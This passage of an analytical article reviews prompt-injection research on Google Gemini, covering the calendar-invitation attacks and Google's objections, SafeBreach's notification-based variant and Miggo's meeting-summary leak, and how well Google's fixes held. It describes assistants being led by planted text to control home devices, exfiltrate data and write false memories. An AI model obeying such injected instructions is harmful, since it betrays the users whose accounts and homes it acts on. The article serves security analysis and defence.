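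Some of the real demonstrations were also smaller than their ratings suggest. The email theft, rated critical, sent out the subject line of one email. The theft of meeting details sent out six titles, all placeholders. These tests show that an attacker could get data out of the account, which is the hard part, but not that they could steal a whole inbox.

The team tested real software but, for ethical reasons, used only its own accounts, so the "victim" knew what to ask Gemini and when to say thanks. The paper gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how often attempts to open the shutters worked.

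Perhaps Google meant only that no criminal had used the attacks, which is what Andy Wen, its Workspace security director, told WIRED. If so, "theoretical" was a poor word for it. The word describes the worm and, more loosely, phishing, but not the eleven attacks that the team carried out on a live product.

### Who can add an event to a calendar

Wen also told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add invitations to a person's calendar. If the defaults would have kept a stranger's invitation off the calendar, the attack would have worked only on someone who had loosened those settings or accepted the invitation.

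Google's help page *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings for adding invitations to a calendar. "From everyone" adds every invitation automatically. "Only if the sender is known" adds those from the user's contacts, organisation or previous correspondents, and leaves the rest as emails. With the third setting, an event appears only after the user responds to the emailed invitation. The page doesn't identify a default.

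Most of the other evidence suggests that the default was "From everyone", at least for many accounts in 2025. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the middle setting as an option, and the technology site Chrome Unboxed reported at the time that Calendar would still show everyone's invitations by default. Oliveira's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (December 2025), a guide for Brown University, calls "From everyone" Google's default. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement from August 2026, gives the same default.

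Two scheduling-software companies describe something different. Zeeg's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* tells customers that Google turned on the known-sender setting "for some users" from 15 February, but doesn't give the year. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes the stricter setting as the default for everyone. Both companies have reason to notice, because their customers' bookings can fail to appear when Google holds back an invitation.

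The most likely explanation is that the default differs between accounts. Administrators of company and university accounts can set their own default, and Google may have changed it for some personal users and not others. If so, the researchers may have loosened the setting on their test accounts, as Wen says, even though many people already had the looser setting, as the researchers say. The paper doesn't state which setting the test accounts used. According to WIRED, the researchers responded to Wen by pointing to other routes into Gemini, without confirming or denying that they had changed anything.

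The team replies that it had also demonstrated some of the attacks with an email subject or a document title. The paper supports this for email. The team used only an email to start the Zoom call and to steal an email's subject line, and no calendar setting would have stopped either attack. The evidence for document titles is weaker. The paper's summary table lists a shared document as the entry point for the abusive speech and the spam, but its text describes both as calendar attacks. The team describes the attacks on the shutters, the boiler and the lights only with calendar invitations, so Wen's objection does apply to the demonstrations that got the most attention.

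Nassi and colleagues anticipated this objection in their paper. They assume that most people never change the default, and add that Google's own warning about the known-sender setting could discourage people from choosing it. Google still warns on its help page that the setting might reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. The researchers' better argument is that the attacker may be someone the victim knows. A jealous spouse, a boss or a former friend may want to find out where a particular person is or get into that person's home, and Calendar would probably treat all of them as known senders. The stricter setting protects people from strangers, which matters for mass attacks, but does little about someone the victim has already been in touch with.

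Google has since given people more control over invitations. According to thenote.app's summary, from 14 August 2026 administrators could decide which of the three settings their users may choose, partly to reduce the risk from malicious content. In the same month, Google (2026) announced that users could block a person in Calendar, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that sender. Blocking helps against persistent spam but is less useful against an injected instruction, which may need only one invitation and one question to Gemini.

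### Rarity and difficulty

Wen and the researchers agree that real prompt injection attacks are rare, but they draw different conclusions. Wen, who called them "exceedingly rare" in August 2025, was hopeful about the outlook for ordinary users. The researchers' paper gives the "minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" as one reason why the industry underestimates the danger.

Wen gave no figure and did not explain how Google counts attacks. Any such count is likely to be too low, because Google will usually not count injections that its detectors miss. The true number could still have been small.

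But the rarity of the attacks doesn't show that they are difficult. Criminals may have had easier ways to make money, and few homes let Gemini control the shutters. The researchers are not entirely consistent about how difficult the attacks were. They told WIRED that pretty much anyone could write such prompts without technical knowledge. In their risk scores, however, they assume an attacker with the skills of a computing graduate, although their scale includes a category for laypeople. Rehberger, who had done similar work alone, told WIRED that the attacks might take a hacker some effort.

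Most of that effort goes into finding a text that works. The paper points out that reaching more victims after that only means sending more invitations. Google's aim of making attacks take more effort therefore makes sense, particularly if each successful text soon stops working.

Newer evidence shows that criminals do use calendar invitations, but to target people rather than AI assistants. In *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, Grossi (2026) explains that Brown University switched its users to the known-sender setting because of a global increase in "calendar phishing". Scammers were placing events with malicious links directly on people's calendars, often without an accompanying email or in ways that got past the university's filters. These events contain no instructions for an AI assistant, so they don't contradict Wen. They do make it hard to argue that invitations from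 strangers are an impractical way to reach a victim, because a scammer who already sends them in bulk would only need to change the text.

### Whether the fixes held

The best outside evidence in Google's favour comes from Yair. He began his follow-up research by trying the known form of delayed tool invocation, and Gemini refused every time. He doesn't say how many times he tried, but he had helped to develop the original attacks and wanted this one to work, so his failure is more convincing than Google's retests of its own product. He also ran into a new defence, a check on web addresses before Gemini would open them.

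A later variant, which reached Gemini through message notifications instead of the calendar, nevertheless restored most of the earlier effects. SafeBreach's examples include controlling home devices and starting a Zoom call, but not stealing emails or deleting appointments. The variant also planted a false entry in Gemini's long-term memory, which the team had been unable to do before.

Yair reported the variant to Google on 17 August 2025, eleven days after the Black Hat talk, so he must have found it while Google's first round of fixes was still new. Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that it had mitigated the variant. SafeBreach published the research on 3 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same months for the report and the patch. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have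 Exposed Millions of Android Users*, researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the real world.

According to SafeBreach, Google treated the report as a high priority and responded by improving its content classifier. SafeBreach thanks Google for its quick work but does not describe a retest, so the evidence that this second fix works is Google's own confirmation. SafeBreach also mentions no change to the safeguard the variant bypassed. If Google changed only the classifier, that safeguard would still have the same gap, and an attacker who disguised the text well enough to get past the classifier might exploit it again.

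The calendar also needed more work. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that an invitation could still make Gemini leak a summary of the user's private meetings. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that the attacker could see the summary in some enterprise configurations, which narrows the risk. Google confirmed the flaw and mitigated it. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told Bleeping Computer that attackers could still manipulate Gemini despite the changes Google made after the SafeBreach work, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

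Google had said it now required user confirmation for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data. Yet in the attack Miggo reported, Gemini wrote the private summary into a new calendar event, and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes this as happening without user interaction, apart from the routine question that set it off. Creating an event usually isn't risky, so perhaps Google did not class it that way. It became harmful here because of what the event contained and who could read it, which a rule based only on the type of action would miss. The rule that Nassi and colleagues proposed, which requires approval whenever an operation involves outside data, should have caught it, but would also produce many more requests for approval.

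Another of the team's proposals, a word list and a search for the @ sign, would be of little help against a polite request to summarise some meetings. Miggo's researchers said that their instructions looked like something a user might plausibly ask for, and concluded that simple pattern-based defences are inadequate.

SafeBreach and Miggo both sell security products, so they benefit when customers doubt that an AI company's own defences are enough. SafeBreach's post ends by inviting readers to book a discussion with one of its experts. Google accepted both findings, so the facts are fairly reliable, but the firms' broader conclusions deserve more caution, especially Miggo's advice that companies need systems that interpret the intent of a request while the application is running.

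Yair blames the shortcomings of existing approaches on how assistants are built. He argues that as long as one model takes in both the developer's instructions and outside text, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. Google's security team also sees no final solution, but relies on routinely collecting new attacks and updating its defences. They disagree on whether this is enough. In its favour, the original delayed trigger stopped working, and Google closed the later gaps once it knew about them. But Google learned of those gaps from outsiders who chose to report them, and the second SafeBreach report took almost three months to resolve. A criminal who found the same gap would have had at least that long to use it, and probably longer, since nobody would have told Google to start looking.
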